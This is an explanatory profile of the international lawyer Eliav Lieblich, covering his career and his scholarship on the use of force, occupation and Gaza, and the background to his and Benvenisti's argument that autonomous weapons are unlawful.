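# Eliav Lieblich: His Career, His Scholarship on War and His Work on Autonomous Weapons

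## Who is Eliav Lieblich, and how did he come to his post at Tel Aviv University?

Eliav Lieblich is a professor of international law at Tel Aviv University. His writing on war covers when a state may use force, how its forces must behave once fighting begins, and the history and theory behind both sets of rules. He has written one book alone and two with co-authors, and he has taught as a visitor at law schools in the United States, Canada and Germany.

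Readers who work on artificial intelligence usually know Eliav Lieblich from one chapter, "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare: Why Autonomous Weapons Systems are Unlawful". He wrote it with Eyal Benvenisti, also an international lawyer, for a collection on autonomous weapons that Cambridge University Press published in 2016. They argued that a state owes it to the people it may kill to exercise discretion, and that autonomous weapons cannot do this. Lieblich also published two related pieces, one in Hebrew with Benvenisti and one alone, which had less lasting influence. The rest of his work is mostly on other subjects, but readers need some of its vocabulary to follow the argument about weapons.

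### The legal terms

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called *jus in bello* or the law of armed conflict, is the law on how the parties may use force once an armed conflict exists. The two are separate, so a soldier who takes care to spare civilians complies with IHL even if his government's invasion is unlawful under *jus ad bellum*. Occupation is control by a state's forces over territory that is not its own, and it gives that state duties towards the people living there.

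The Iraq war raised questions under all three headings. *Jus ad bellum* governs whether the United States and its allies could lawfully invade in 2003, and IHL governs how their troops chose what to bomb. Once they held the country, they were occupiers. In June 2004, an interim Iraqi government took over and agreed to their staying. Lieblich noted in *Intervention and Consent* (2011) that from then on they had arguably stopped being occupiers and become interveners on the government's behalf.

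Administrative law looks like the odd one out because it is mostly domestic and mostly about peacetime. It governs how public officials use their powers over individuals, such as when a licensing officer turns down a trader or a police commander bans a march. Lieblich and Benvenisti brought it into a debate that other lawyers had largely conducted in terms of international humanitarian law.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone is an AWS if a crew sends it to search an area and it strikes whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle, but not if a pilot steers it remotely.

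### Jerusalem and New York

Lieblich studied law jointly with Islamic and Middle Eastern studies at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, graduating with an LL.B. magna cum laude in March 2006. His curriculum vitae lists a prize from that year for an outstanding student specialising in human rights. He taught in the faculty's human rights clinic from 2004, and in 2008 he also taught in a clinic that gave legal aid in Sderot, an Israeli town close to the Gaza Strip.

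Between those two periods of clinical teaching, he clerked in 2006 and 2007 for David Cheshin, an acting (temporary) justice of the Supreme Court of Israel. He joined the Israeli bar in December 2007.

He then went to Columbia Law School in New York on a Norman E. Alexander scholarship, which he held from 2008 to 2012. He earned an LL.M., a master's degree in law, in 2009, and served as managing editor of the *Columbia Journal of European Law*. His earliest listed article, on the status of mercenaries under IHL, also appeared in 2009, in the *Bucerius Law Journal* in Hamburg.

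Lieblich received his doctorate, a J.S.D. (Doctor of the Science of Law), from Columbia in 2012. The J.S.D. is a research degree for people who already have a law degree, earned, like a Ph.D., by writing a dissertation. It is easy to confuse with the J.D., the three-year professional degree most American lawyers have.

### The dissertation

His dissertation, *Intervention in Civil Wars* (2012), is about whether a government facing an armed rebellion can make a foreign army's use of force lawful by inviting that army to help.

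Lieblich's 2011 article on Iraq and other cases and his first book almost certainly belong to the same project as his dissertation, though no source explains how the three texts relate. In the article, written while he was a doctoral candidate, he divided the problem of consent in two. He addressed the dealings between the consenting party and the outside state, and postponed the question of who inside a divided country has the standing to consent. He takes up that second question in the abstract of his dissertation, *Intervention in Civil Wars*, including the possibility that the power to consent passes from the government to its opponents. The book, *International Law and Civil Wars* (Routledge, 2013), has the same subtitle as the dissertation, "Intervention and Consent". The second sentence of the publisher's description is nearly identical to the first sentence of the dissertation's abstract,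 and the book's first chapter has almost the same heading as a section of the article.

So the article is very probably an early version of part of the dissertation, and the book a revised version of the whole. In 2011 Lieblich avoided the term "civil war" because he found it imprecise, but a year later he used it in the title of his dissertation, and then in the title of the book.

Lieblich's dissertation supervisor was most likely Michael W. Doyle, a professor at Columbia. The dissertation's catalogue record lists no supervisor, so the only evidence is the first footnote of the article, where Lieblich thanks Doyle "for his supervision" without saying of what. He very likely meant the dissertation, since he was a doctoral candidate at Columbia and the article was on his dissertation topic.

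Doyle would have been a natural choice. He teaches in Columbia's law school, its school of international affairs and its department of political science, and his best-known idea is that liberal democracies do not go to war with one another. He has also long been interested in intervention. Columbia Law School's *Michael W. Doyle* lists among his recent books one from 2015 on John Stuart Mill and the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Lieblich cites Mill's 1859 essay on non-intervention in the opening pages of his article.

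### From Herzliya to Tel Aviv

While still working on his doctorate, Lieblich spent 2010–2011 at the Tel Aviv law faculty, six years before he joined its staff. He was a visiting scholar at its Cegla Center, which supports interdisciplinary research on law. The following year he was a fellow in international law at the Institute for National Security Studies, a research institute on Israeli security policy that was then linked to the university.

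Lieblich's first regular academic post was at the Radzyner law school of the Interdisciplinary Center (IDC) Herzliya, a private institution north of Tel Aviv that is now Reichman University. He was a lecturer there, the equivalent of an American assistant professor, from 2012 to 2016. Every June from 2012 to 2015, he helped organise a workshop there on current problems in the law of armed conflict. He also kept up his contacts at Tel Aviv University, where he spoke twice at the law faculty's international law forum in the spring of 2014.

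Most of Lieblich's work on autonomous weapons dates from his years at Herzliya. He was a lecturer there in April 2014, when he and Benvenisti presented a paper on the subject in Florence. He was still at Herzliya in April 2016, when he spoke in Geneva at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed such weapons. He developed his argument as a junior academic with one book to his name, before he became a professor at Tel Aviv, the post given in later biographical notes.

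Tel Aviv University appointed Lieblich senior lecturer in October 2016 and professor in 2020. His faculty profile, *Prof. Eliav Lieblich*, lists senior lecturer as the equivalent of associate professor.

After his appointment, Lieblich held an Alon Fellowship from 2017 to 2020, which Israel's Council for Higher Education gives to outstanding young scholars. The Israel Science Foundation has given him three grants: one on the law and ethics of proportionality (2017–2019), one on the law of occupation (2019–2022) and one on "wars of recovery" (2023–2026), in which a state fights to retake territory held by another state. He and Benvenisti published their book *Occupation in International Law* in 2022, the year the second grant ended, and the third grant shares its name with a 2023 article. None of the grants was for work on autonomous weapons.

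He has often held posts abroad since joining the faculty. He was a visiting associate professor at Northwestern University's law school in autumn 2017 and a visiting professor at Columbia, where he had earned his doctorate ten years earlier, in autumn 2022. In spring 2023 he held a research fellowship at the Freie Universität Berlin. For 2024–2025 the University of Cologne made him its first Hans Kelsen Visiting Professor for the History and Theory of International Law. Kelsen was an Austrian jurist who taught at Cologne until 1933, and Lieblich had published an essay about him in 2019. In autumn 2025 Lieblich was a distinguished visitor at the University of Toronto.

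The University of Cologne's page, *Eliav Lieblich*, gives his term as Kelsen professor as 2024–2025, and Tel Aviv University now describes the post in the past tense. Some out-of-date notices still place him at Cologne. The University of Cambridge (2025), for example, described him as "currently" the Kelsen professor as late as 17 November 2025. He kept his Tel Aviv professorship in 2026, and the latest appointment on the faculty's list is the Toronto visit.

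### Editor and prizewinner

Lieblich is a general editor of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, an annual volume of research on the law of armed conflict. He edited the 2021 volume, on cultures of international humanitarian law, and the 2022 volume, on neighboring bodies of law, with Heike Krieger and others. He is also preparing a research handbook on legal theory and war with Tom Dannenbaum, which Edward Elgar Publishing plans to release in 2027.

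His other editorial role is at *Just Security*, an online journal on law and national security where lawyers often comment on a conflict within days of an event. He has published there since 2015, and Just Security's *Eliav Lieblich* lists 25 items under his name. He is a member of the board of editors, according to both the journal's profile of him and Tel Aviv University. The web address of Just Security's notice about his 2025 prize contains the words "executive editor", which is a separate rank on the journal's *Masthead*, but the notice itself, which is older than the profile, has only "JS Editor".

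Lieblich has also written opinion pieces for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* since 2010, several of them on the status of the Palestinian territories. In March 2014 he joined the board of Gisha, an Israeli organisation that works for Palestinians' freedom of movement.

The prize in the *Just Security* notice was the Max Planck-Cambridge Prize for International Law. The Lauterpacht Centre for International Law in Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg award it jointly every second year. It goes to a mid-career scholar and is worth 20,000 euros, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck-Cambridge-Prize for International Law*. The earlier winners were Nico Krisch, Sundhya Pahuja and Emily Crawford. The University of Cambridge (2025) announced Lieblich's award on 14 January 2025, and he received it in Cambridge on 14 November.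 Two postdoctoral researchers, Fabian Eichberger and Liana Minkova, interviewed him for the occasion, and the *Heidelberg Journal of International Law* published their *Interview with Professor Eliav Lieblich* (2026) the following summer.

According to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's *Max Planck-Cambridge Prize for International Law*, a committee of eight chooses the winner. Each centre sends one director and three postdoctoral researchers, so younger scholars hold six of the eight seats. In 2025 the committee unanimously chose Lieblich, calling him an "outstanding, innovative, and highly original scholar" and a leading authority in *ius in bello* and *ius contra bellum*. Some lawyers prefer the term *ius contra bellum* ("law against war") to *jus ad bellum* because the modern law mostly forbids war and permits it only by exception. In the reasons that the Max Planck Institute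 for Comparative Public Law and International Law published in *MaxCamPIL 2025*, the committee also credited him with major contributions to the history, theory and methodology of international law, and described him as an example to younger scholars.

Prize citations are usually generous, and this one did not single out any book or article or mention autonomous weapons. The committee's praise is therefore better evidence of his standing among international lawyers than of which arguments persuaded them.

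## What has he argued about when states may use force and what they owe to those affected?

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Much of Lieblich's work concerns situations that this rule fits badly, such as when a government invites a foreign army into its civil war or fights an armed group at home, when an army holds land but denies occupying it, or when a state strikes back after an attack has ended.

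### Foreign troops by invitation

A state may ordinarily send troops into another country if that country agrees. But in a civil war, the two sides are fighting over who speaks for the country, so it is unclear whose agreement counts.

In his 2011 article in the *Boston University International Law Journal*, Lieblich treated a government's invitation to a foreign army as an international agreement. The general law of treaties voids an agreement that one side obtains by unlawfully threatening force, so a foreign army cannot make its presence lawful by threatening a weak government into inviting it.

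His 2013 book, *International Law and Civil Wars*, is about who can invite foreign intervention in a civil war. Under the traditional test of effective control, a government can consent on the country's behalf as long as it controls enough of the territory. According to the LSE Review of Books' *Book Review: International Law and Civil Wars*, Lieblich traced the question from the American Civil War to the present and described a move from effective control to effective protection. Under the newer test, a government that still governs from the capital may have lost the power to consent because it no longer protects its people.

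The choice of test makes a large difference in Syria. President Bashar al-Assad's forces fired on protesters in 2011, and the protests grew into a civil war. By the summer of 2015 the government had lost large parts of the country. It asked Russia for help, and Russian aircraft began bombing that September. Under the control test, it is unclear whether Assad could validly invite Russia, since he held Damascus but not most of the country. His invitation looks much weaker under the protection test, because his own forces were killing civilians.

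Other lawyers would use neither test. Lieblich's short 2019 piece, *The International Wrongfulness of Unlawful Consensual Interventions*, describes two camps. Those he calls "strict-abstentionists" hold that outsiders must stay out once the fighting reaches a certain level, whoever invites them. They often appeal to self-determination, arguing that a government that needs foreign troops to survive has probably lost the support of much of its population, and that outsiders should not tip the balance. The other camp presumes that governments may invite help, subject to some limits. Russia's intervention in Syria was unlawful on the first view and probably lawful on the second.

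The presumption in favour of governments is the main rival to Lieblich's approach. Its practical advantage is that outsiders can usually tell who the government is, whereas they are much less reliable judges of whether it protects its people, especially when they already want to join the war on one side.

After writing a dissertation and a book on the subject, Lieblich asked in *Why can't we agree on when governments can consent to external intervention?* (2020) why the question has stayed open for decades. He did not take a position on what the law is or should be. He used three approaches: an instrumental one, which judges a rule by its results, a critical one, which looks for tensions inside legal doctrine, and an ethical one. Under the instrumental approach, he found that people struggle to agree even on which results they want. His article probably describes the debate accurately. He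 has also worked on the question as a member of the International Law Association's committee on military assistance on request.

### Force against armed groups

Syria also raises the question of whether Assad had any right to wage war on his opponents. The UN Charter does not settle this, because it bans only force between states. In the *Just Security* post *What Law Applies to the Resort to Force Against Non-State Actors?* (2016), Lieblich wrote that lawyers could assess how the regime and Russia fought but had no satisfying way to judge the resort to force or the intervention itself.

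Lawyers usually fill the gap by asking whether an armed conflict exists. If it does, IHL applies, and its rules on killing are looser than those for the police. A soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping suspect. Lieblich objected that this reasoning is circular. An armed conflict exists, as a matter of fact, once people are attacking one another, so a government that wants the looser rules can provoke a war and then cite the war as its justification.

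Lieblich argues at length in *Internal Jus ad Bellum* (2016) that human rights law already contains a rule on starting a civil war. Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary" killing. Lawyers had tended to assume that a wartime killing is arbitrary only if it breaks IHL, which would mean that human rights law adds nothing. Lieblich applied the ban to the earlier decision to start fighting. A police officer may use lethal force only to defend someone, and Lieblich saw no reason to exempt a government's much larger decision to send in the army. In his view, hostilities are lawful only against a threat to life or limb comparable to the threat that hostilities themselves create. If a government starts a war without facing such a threat, the deaths that follow may be arbitrary even if its soldiers obey IHL.

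The rule applies to rebels as well as governments. Lieblich took its moral basis from revisionist just war theory, a school of philosophy that judges killing in war by the same moral standards as killing elsewhere. He rejected sovereignty, self-determination and democratic entitlement as grounds for an internal war, because all three are claims by collectives. Neither lawful sovereignty alone nor representing a people without a state alone entitles a government or rebel movement to start a war.

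Under his theory, a foreign army's right to fight at a government's invitation also depends on whether that government was itself entitled to fight. If Assad began the hostilities without justification, his consent could not make Russia's part in them lawful, because a government cannot escape its own human rights duties by having another state do the fighting.

Jan Hessbruegge, who was about to publish a book on human rights and self-defence, replied to Lieblich in Just Security's *The Right to Life as the Jus ad Bellum of Non-International Armed Conflict*. He agreed that the right to life limits a government's resort to war, but thought Lieblich had derived this limit from the wrong exception to that right. The police have a narrow power to shoot in defence of life and no power to wage war on the population, so he thought Lieblich was deriving a greater power from a lesser one. He feared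 this would blur the line between policing and war and in time erode the strict rules on policing. He preferred Article 2(2)(c) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits killing when it is absolutely necessary to lawfully put down an insurrection. On his reading, the armed group must use military force first, or be about to, and the army must return to policing once the military threat has ended.

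In most cases the two theories give the same result. Lieblich had already mentioned the insurrection clause, though he read it as another case of self-defence. The theories could give different results if an armed group seized a province without bloodshed. Hessbruegge could probably call that an insurrection and allow a military response if policing had no chance of working, while Lieblich would first need a serious threat to someone's life. Hessbruegge's version is closer to the European text, but the Covenant, which binds far more states, has no insurrection clause, so Hessbruegge has to read one into it.

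Other lawyers reject Lieblich's approach entirely. Forcese (2024), in *Use of Force and Self-Determination*, concluded from state practice that *jus ad bellum* generally does not apply to force inside a state, except under colonial rule and in similar cases of foreign domination. This is probably still the orthodox view. Lieblich's theory is best understood as a proposal about how courts and states should read the right to life, and as such it has had some influence. A later *Just Security* analysis used it to discuss whether oppressed communities have a limited right to rebel.

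Lieblich also examined the line between policing and war in "The Case against Police Militarization", which he and Adam Shinar, an Israeli constitutional lawyer, published in the *Michigan Journal of Race & Law* in 2018. They argued that the main problem with equipping and deploying police like soldiers is that it treats citizens as a threat from the outset, whether or not it leads to more violence. The article won an Israeli prize for young faculty.

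### Occupation and Gaza

Lieblich and Benvenisti wrote *Occupation in International Law* for an Oxford University Press series of introductions. According to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's *Occupation in International Law* (2022), the main principle of the law of occupation is that an occupier never gains sovereignty and has only the powers of a temporary trustee. It must weigh the safety of its own forces against the rights of the absent sovereign and the local population. Benvenisti and Lieblich meant the book for people living under occupation and the organisations that help them, as well as states and academics.

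An occupation begins when an army gains effective control of foreign territory, even if the army has not declared an occupation or set up a military government. The army must then restore and ensure public order and safety as far as possible, and respect the existing local law unless something absolutely prevents it. It may not annex the land or settle its own people there, and it may destroy property only in cases of extreme necessity.

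It is harder to tell when an occupation has ended. In principle it ends when effective control ends, but an army can withdraw and keep some of its power. Israel pulled its troops and settlers out of Gaza in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the crossings. Aeyal Gross, a colleague of Lieblich's at Tel Aviv, has long defended a "functional" approach, under which a state keeps the duties that match the powers it still exercises. Lieblich responded to Gross's book on the subject in a 2017 online symposium, and his own research grant on occupation was for work on an era of "disaggregated control". In 2024 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Israel's obligations in Gaza had remained commensurate with its degree of control. Gross (2025) concluded from this, in *The Functional Approach as Lex Lata*, that the court had in effect adopted his approach.

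On 8 August 2025 the Israeli cabinet approved a plan to take Gaza City and move its population elsewhere. The official decision called this a "takeover" and avoided "occupation". Israeli media reported that the attorney general had told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that he could not occupy territory without taking responsibility for it, and that Netanyahu had denied planning an occupation. Lieblich responded within days in *More of the Same, But Worse* (Just Security, 2025).

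Lieblich called the distinction between taking over territory and occupying it "nonsense", because occupation depends on control, not on what a government calls it. He wrote that most international lawyers already considered Gaza occupied, but that the plan still mattered legally because an occupier's duties grow with its control, and a territory can in that sense become "more occupied".

Lieblich then asked why Netanyahu cared so much about the word. Administering Gaza lawfully would take a military government, police and a huge rebuilding effort, and Israel had neither the troops nor the will. Netanyahu also would not work with a credible Palestinian authority that could do the job instead. Lieblich concluded that the aim was to hold as much land as possible with as few civilians on it as possible. The army would clear an area of people and destroy much of it, and the government would then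 argue that it owed the civilians nothing because they were gone. This argument fails in law because residents who have fled keep their rights and their property. Lieblich warned that the plan would very likely lead at least to forcible transfer and deportation, a crime against humanity. He saw no lawful way to carry it out and called for an end to the war.

Israel's Supreme Court had taken a different view of Gaza a few months earlier, in *Gisha v Government of Israel*, decided on 27 March 2025. The case takes its name from the organisation whose board Lieblich joined in 2014. Ori Pomson, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, described the judgment in the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2025 Symposium* (2025). The court considered three tests for occupation: whether the foreign army is physically present, whether it can exercise governmental authority, and whether the previous government no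 longer can. President Yitzhak Amit found that Israel was not occupying Gaza. The second test was not met because Israeli troops mostly raided an area and left, and the third was not met because Hamas still governed much of the Strip. Amit relied heavily on secret evidence from the state, and he could not fully explain his reasons.

Amit had ruled on an earlier stage of the war, so his judgment does not settle the status of the territory Israel planned to take in August. He and Lieblich still disagree, however, about what follows from Israel's inability to perform an occupier's duties. Amit treated it as a sign that Israel was not an occupier, while Lieblich argued that it would make the new occupation unlawful. Lieblich's view seems preferable, because under Amit's test an army could avoid those duties by bringing too few people to govern the land it holds. But Pomson is right to be more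 careful about the ICJ. Lieblich wrote that the court had confirmed that Gaza was occupied, but its statement about continuing obligations was narrower.

Lieblich has also applied the law of occupation to Turkey, which invaded northeast Syria in October 2019 and said that it was defending itself against Kurdish-led armed groups. In *Assessing Turkey's "Resettlement" Plans in Syria under the Law of Occupation* (Just Security, 2019), he and Benvenisti argued that even a state that invades in lawful self-defence takes on an occupier's duties if it gains control of the land.

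### What the ban on force is for

*Jus ad bellum* traditionally protects states. If one country invades another, the legal victim is the invaded country, and the invader's soldiers may lawfully kill the conscripts defending it as long as they obey IHL. In 2018, however, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in its General Comment 36 that a state that commits aggression automatically violates the right to life of the people it kills. On that view, conscripts killed by the invader are also victims of a human rights violation.

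Lieblich examined this position in *The Humanization of Jus Ad Bellum* (2020), published in the *European Journal of International Law* the following year. He found two further claims in the comment: that states have a responsibility to oppose aggression, and that a state may violate the right to life by failing to make a reasonable attempt to settle a dispute peacefully. Accepting these claims means giving up the idea that *jus ad bellum* is purely a matter between states. Lieblich welcomed this change but saw two main risks. One was the "securitization" of human rights, in which they become part of the case for military measures. The other was the "depoliticization" of war, in which people lose sight of its political causes.

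Other scholars have worried about the effect on soldiers. IHL gives both sides the same rules and protects fighters from prosecution for lawful acts of war, partly so that even an aggressor's soldiers have a reason to follow the rules. Jackson and Akande (2022), in *The Right to Life and the Jus ad Bellum*, considered whether the committee's position weakens that incentive. If everything an aggressor's army does is already unlawful, its soldiers may see less reason to spare civilians. One way to avoid this problem is to prosecute only the leaders who chose the war.

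*Wars of Recovery* (2023) involves the same choice between states and individuals. The hard case is a war to retake land decades after the fighting over it stopped. Azerbaijan fought roughly such a war in 2020, when it attacked Armenian-held territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Akande and Tzanakopoulos argued in *Legal* (2021) that such a war can be lawful self-defence because an occupation that began with an unlawful attack is a continuing attack. Their opponents answer that a long and quiet occupation has become a territorial dispute, which states must settle peacefully.

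Lieblich argued, without choosing a side, that each position depends on unstated beliefs about what the ban on force is for. To decide the question, a lawyer has to take a position on international stability, justice, and what can justify killing people or asking soldiers to die. The passage of time makes this harder because its effect depends on what a person values most. Someone who cares most about a state's title to its land may think that forty years change nothing, while someone who cares most about individuals will notice that many people in the territory were born there. He concluded that writers should state their assumptions, and that a war of recovery would remain highly contestable even if it were legal. His analysis clarifies the debate but gives little help to a government's legal adviser, who has to say whether such a war would be legal.

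He was more definite about forcible reprisals, which are attacks that punish another state for something it has already done. International lawyers agree that reprisals are unlawful, but states still carry them out. In 2024, for example, Iran twice fired missiles at Israel in response to Israeli attacks, and Israel struck back both times. Lieblich used this exchange as his main example in *The Death and Life of the Prohibition on Forcible Reprisals* (2025), which the *Yale Journal of International Law* published in 2026.

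Lieblich wrote that lawyers accepted reprisals before the UN Charter for three reasons. States had no common judge, so they had to enforce their own rights. Lawyers did not separate self-defence from punishment. And international law was about the rights of states, so it mattered little that the people harmed had done nothing wrong. The drafters of the Charter tried to reverse all three assumptions. He argued that they are now returning, because the great powers are too divided to act as a judge and some lawyers have stretched self-defence until it resembles punishment.

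Lieblich therefore wanted a reason against reprisals that would hold even if courts and the Security Council never worked. He found it by defining a reprisal as "opportunistic harm", which in moral philosophy usually means harming someone because the harm is useful, rather than to stop a threat they pose. For example, a missile strike on a launcher that is about to fire removes a threat, but a strike on a different base after the attack is over uses the people killed there to send a message.

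Yishai Beer, a professor at the Herzliya law school where Lieblich used to teach, takes the opposite view, arguing in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law* that the law should permit and regulate "defensive reprisals". He reasons that because the Security Council can rarely act and measures short of force often fail, a state that suffers repeated small attacks should be able to hit back as a last resort. Both men accept that enforcement is weak, but they differ on whether deterring the next attack counts as defence. Beer's argument is strongest where the same group attacks every few weeks, because the last attack and the next are then hard to separate, and a definition of opportunistic harm does not by itself show how to separate them.

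### Legal argument and Israeli politics

In "Whataboutism in International Law" (*Harvard International Law Journal*, 2024), Lieblich wrote about how states often answer criticism of their conduct by pointing to someone else's. A domestic court can dismiss other people's crimes as irrelevant to a defendant's case, but most disputes between states never reach a court, so complaints about double standards tend to become part of the legal argument.

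Lieblich has also written about Israel's constitution. In January 2023 the government announced a plan to curb the Supreme Court's powers and gain more control over the choice of judges. Lieblich and Shinar responded in February with "The End of Israel's Democracy?" in *Foreign Affairs*. They later joined Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, Tamar Hostovsky Brandes and Yaniv Roznai in an article on "scholactivism" (scholarship combined with activism) in the campaign against the plan. Lieblich had himself criticized the court in 2022, in a piece entitled "Wrong to the Core" about its ruling on Masafer Yatta, a group of Palestinian villages in the West Bank.

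Lieblich's concern for individuals is plain in most of his work after 2013. It is the basis of his theory of internal war, and it explains why he welcomed General Comment 36 and why he objects to reprisals. It is less visible in his 2011 article on invitations. In his work on civil war and on Gaza, he also repeatedly argues that a state should not gain legal freedom from a situation it created. He has made this objection to governments that provoke a war in order to use the rules of war, governments that invite a foreign army to do what they may not do themselves, and armies that empty a city and then say they have nobody to look after.

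## How did he and Eyal Benvenisti come to write on autonomous weapons?

Neither Lieblich nor Benvenisti appears to have published an account of how they came to work together. Their ideas are easier to trace, because Lieblich cited his sources, some by Benvenisti and others by himself, when he presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2016.

### Benvenisti and the duties of sovereigns

Benvenisti was far more senior than Lieblich. He earned his doctorate at Yale in 1990 with a dissertation on occupation, taught at the Hebrew University until 2002, and then held a chair in human rights at Tel Aviv until 2019. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Eyal Benvenisti* lists his fields as international, constitutional and administrative law. In 2016 he also became Whewell Professor of International Law at Cambridge, where he directed the Lauterpacht Centre. He is now emeritus at Cambridge and runs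 a research centre on risks to democracy at Tel Aviv, according to the Institut de Droit International's *Eyal Benvenisti*.

Benvenisti's best-known theory is about trusteeship. A trustee controls property but has to manage it for someone else's benefit, and lawyers have often described a government as a trustee for its own people. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) argued that a government is also, to a lesser degree, a trustee for everyone else its decisions affect. He wrote that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but is now more like owning a small apartment in a high-rise with two hundred families.

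He gave three reasons for this. First, a people cannot run its own life if foreign governments make decisions that affect it without having to listen to its members. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners worse than citizens has to justify the difference. Third, each state keeps for itself part of an earth that belongs to everyone, so it owes an explanation to the people it excludes.

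The resulting duties are modest. Benvenisti (2013) listed three in *AJIL Symposium*, a summary for the blog Opinio Juris. A state must take foreigners' interests into account, give those affected a voice, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss. For example, a government planning a dam would have to hear from farmers downstream in the next country, and release water when they needed it if this caused no loss to itself. Otherwise, it could put its own citizens first. These duties bind a state even if other states do not reciprocate.

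Most of them concern how a government makes decisions. Benvenisti took this emphasis from administrative law, and the later argument about weapons has the same emphasis.

Empires used trusteeship to justify ruling other peoples, and Tel Aviv University has described the older concept as "deeply embedded within the brutal imperialism of past centuries". Benvenisti answered that his version only restrains powerful states. It gives foreigners a say in a state's decisions without giving any state a right to intervene abroad.

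The theory has since gained some support from the International Court of Justice, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026) argued in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports him in several respects. But the court was writing about duties to future generations, which are very different from duties to people on the other side of a war.

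### What "War Is Governance" meant

Benvenisti's other contribution was an article with Amichai Cohen, then dean of law at Ono Academic College in Israel. *War is Governance* (Benvenisti and Cohen, 2013) asked why enemies trying to destroy each other would accept rules on how to do it. The two posted a draft in January 2013, and the *Michigan Law Review* published the article in June 2014.

The usual answers are morality and fear of retaliation, and they found both incomplete. Morality is an incomplete answer because military experts and government officials, who were keen to promote national interests, dominated the drafting of the law. Retaliation is a weak threat to a soldier who may not survive the day, or to a government that is about to lose.

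Their own answer was that governments need the law to control their troops. A president has to think about the peace that will follow, while a soldier under fire thinks about surviving and may harm civilians to protect himself. The government cannot watch him closely, and sometimes cannot even watch its generals. In 1982, Israel's prime minister learned from an American envoy that the Israeli army had just entered Beirut.

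International rules help because outsiders can invoke them. If a soldier breaks them, his victims, neutral states and the Red Cross can alert his superiors. Benvenisti and Cohen called this a "fire alarm". They argued that it is most useful to strong armies, which are more likely to invade other countries and deal with foreign civilians, and that these armies therefore have the greatest interest in the law.

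In Geneva, Lieblich cited this article for the premise that modern war is a form of governance and so creates duties like those in administrative law. The article supports him only in part, because Benvenisti and Cohen were mainly explaining how leaders govern their own soldiers, and Lieblich needed a claim about a state's power over foreigners it may kill. The trusteeship article is much closer to that claim.

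Taken alone, "War Is Governance" could even suggest that autonomous weapons will weaken IHL. Benvenisti and Cohen thought modern armies were losing interest in new rules partly because technology had made soldiers easier to monitor. A government whose weapons reliably followed orders would have still less need for such rules to help it control its forces.

### Lieblich's earlier work

Lieblich had his own interest in military technology. His article "Show Us the Films" (*Israel Law Review*, 2012) is about whether international law requires states to disclose what their advanced weapons and sensors record. The question matters because a drone's camera may hold the only footage of a strike, and the state that carried out the strike decides who sees it. He had presented the paper in November 2011 at a Jerusalem conference on applying IHL to new technology.

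In Geneva he cited both "Show Us the Films" and "War Is Governance" for the same premise. His own article came out first, so he probably did not get the idea from Benvenisti and Cohen's draft alone.

He also worked for two official inquiries. On 31 May 2010, Israeli forces raided a flotilla heading for the blockaded Gaza Strip. A commission under Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court justice, examined the raid, and Lieblich lists himself as a legal expert for it in 2010. The first part of the commission's final report found that Israel had complied with international law, according to JURIST's *Commission concludes Israel did not violate international law in flotilla raid* (2011). No source records which questions Lieblich worked on or whether he agreed with the findings.

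The Turkel Commission's *The Public Commission to Examine the Maritime Incident of 31 May 2010* names Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, among the special consultants. Schmitt later defended autonomous weapons in an article with Jeffrey Thurnher, and Lieblich's Geneva paper is partly a reply to that article.

In 2013 Lieblich was a legal expert for a second inquiry, in which the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism examined how drone strikes affect civilians. No source links either inquiry to the start of his interest in autonomous weapons.

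The remaining work is *Transnational Asymmetric Armed Conflict under International Humanitarian Law* (2015), which he wrote with Owen Alterman for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), where he had been a fellow. An asymmetric armed conflict is one between a state and a much weaker opponent, usually a non-state armed group. The book covers whom and what a state may attack in such a conflict, how much harm to civilians is too much, and when the state must investigate its own forces. INSS describes it as a guide to competing positions, written for commanders, policymakers, lawyers and the general public.

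In Geneva, Lieblich cited the book when he described a gap in the protection of civilians. When a state fights an armed group in a failing state, the civilians there have no accountable government to protect them. He concluded that the attacking state, which has the power to decide their fate, must take on some of the responsibility for protecting them. He called such duties "diagonal" because a state owes them to individuals on the other side, and he cited a 2009 article by Benvenisti in support.

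Benvenisti co-wrote the book's foreword, which is good evidence of how close the two men had become. But the book came out after their first draft on autonomous weapons, so it cannot have been the project's starting point. Lieblich had also been a visiting scholar at Benvenisti's faculty, and in June 2014 he commented on a paper at a Tel Aviv conference on sovereignty as trusteeship. By then he and Benvenisti had already presented their first paper on weapons.

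### The debate they joined

In late 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required weapons to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) called this a de facto moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. That was too strong, since, as Lieblich and Benvenisti noted, senior officials could approve exceptions. They argued more persuasively that the department would not have restricted such weapons unless it thought they were a realistic prospect.

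The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began calling for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013. In May 2014, on France's initiative, states held their first expert meeting on the weapons under the CCW (*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, Ethics & International Affairs, 2016). Docherty spoke there for Human Rights Watch, whose staff member Mary Wareham coordinated the campaign. She told delegates that the weapons could not comply with existing law and that new law was the best solution (*Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2014).

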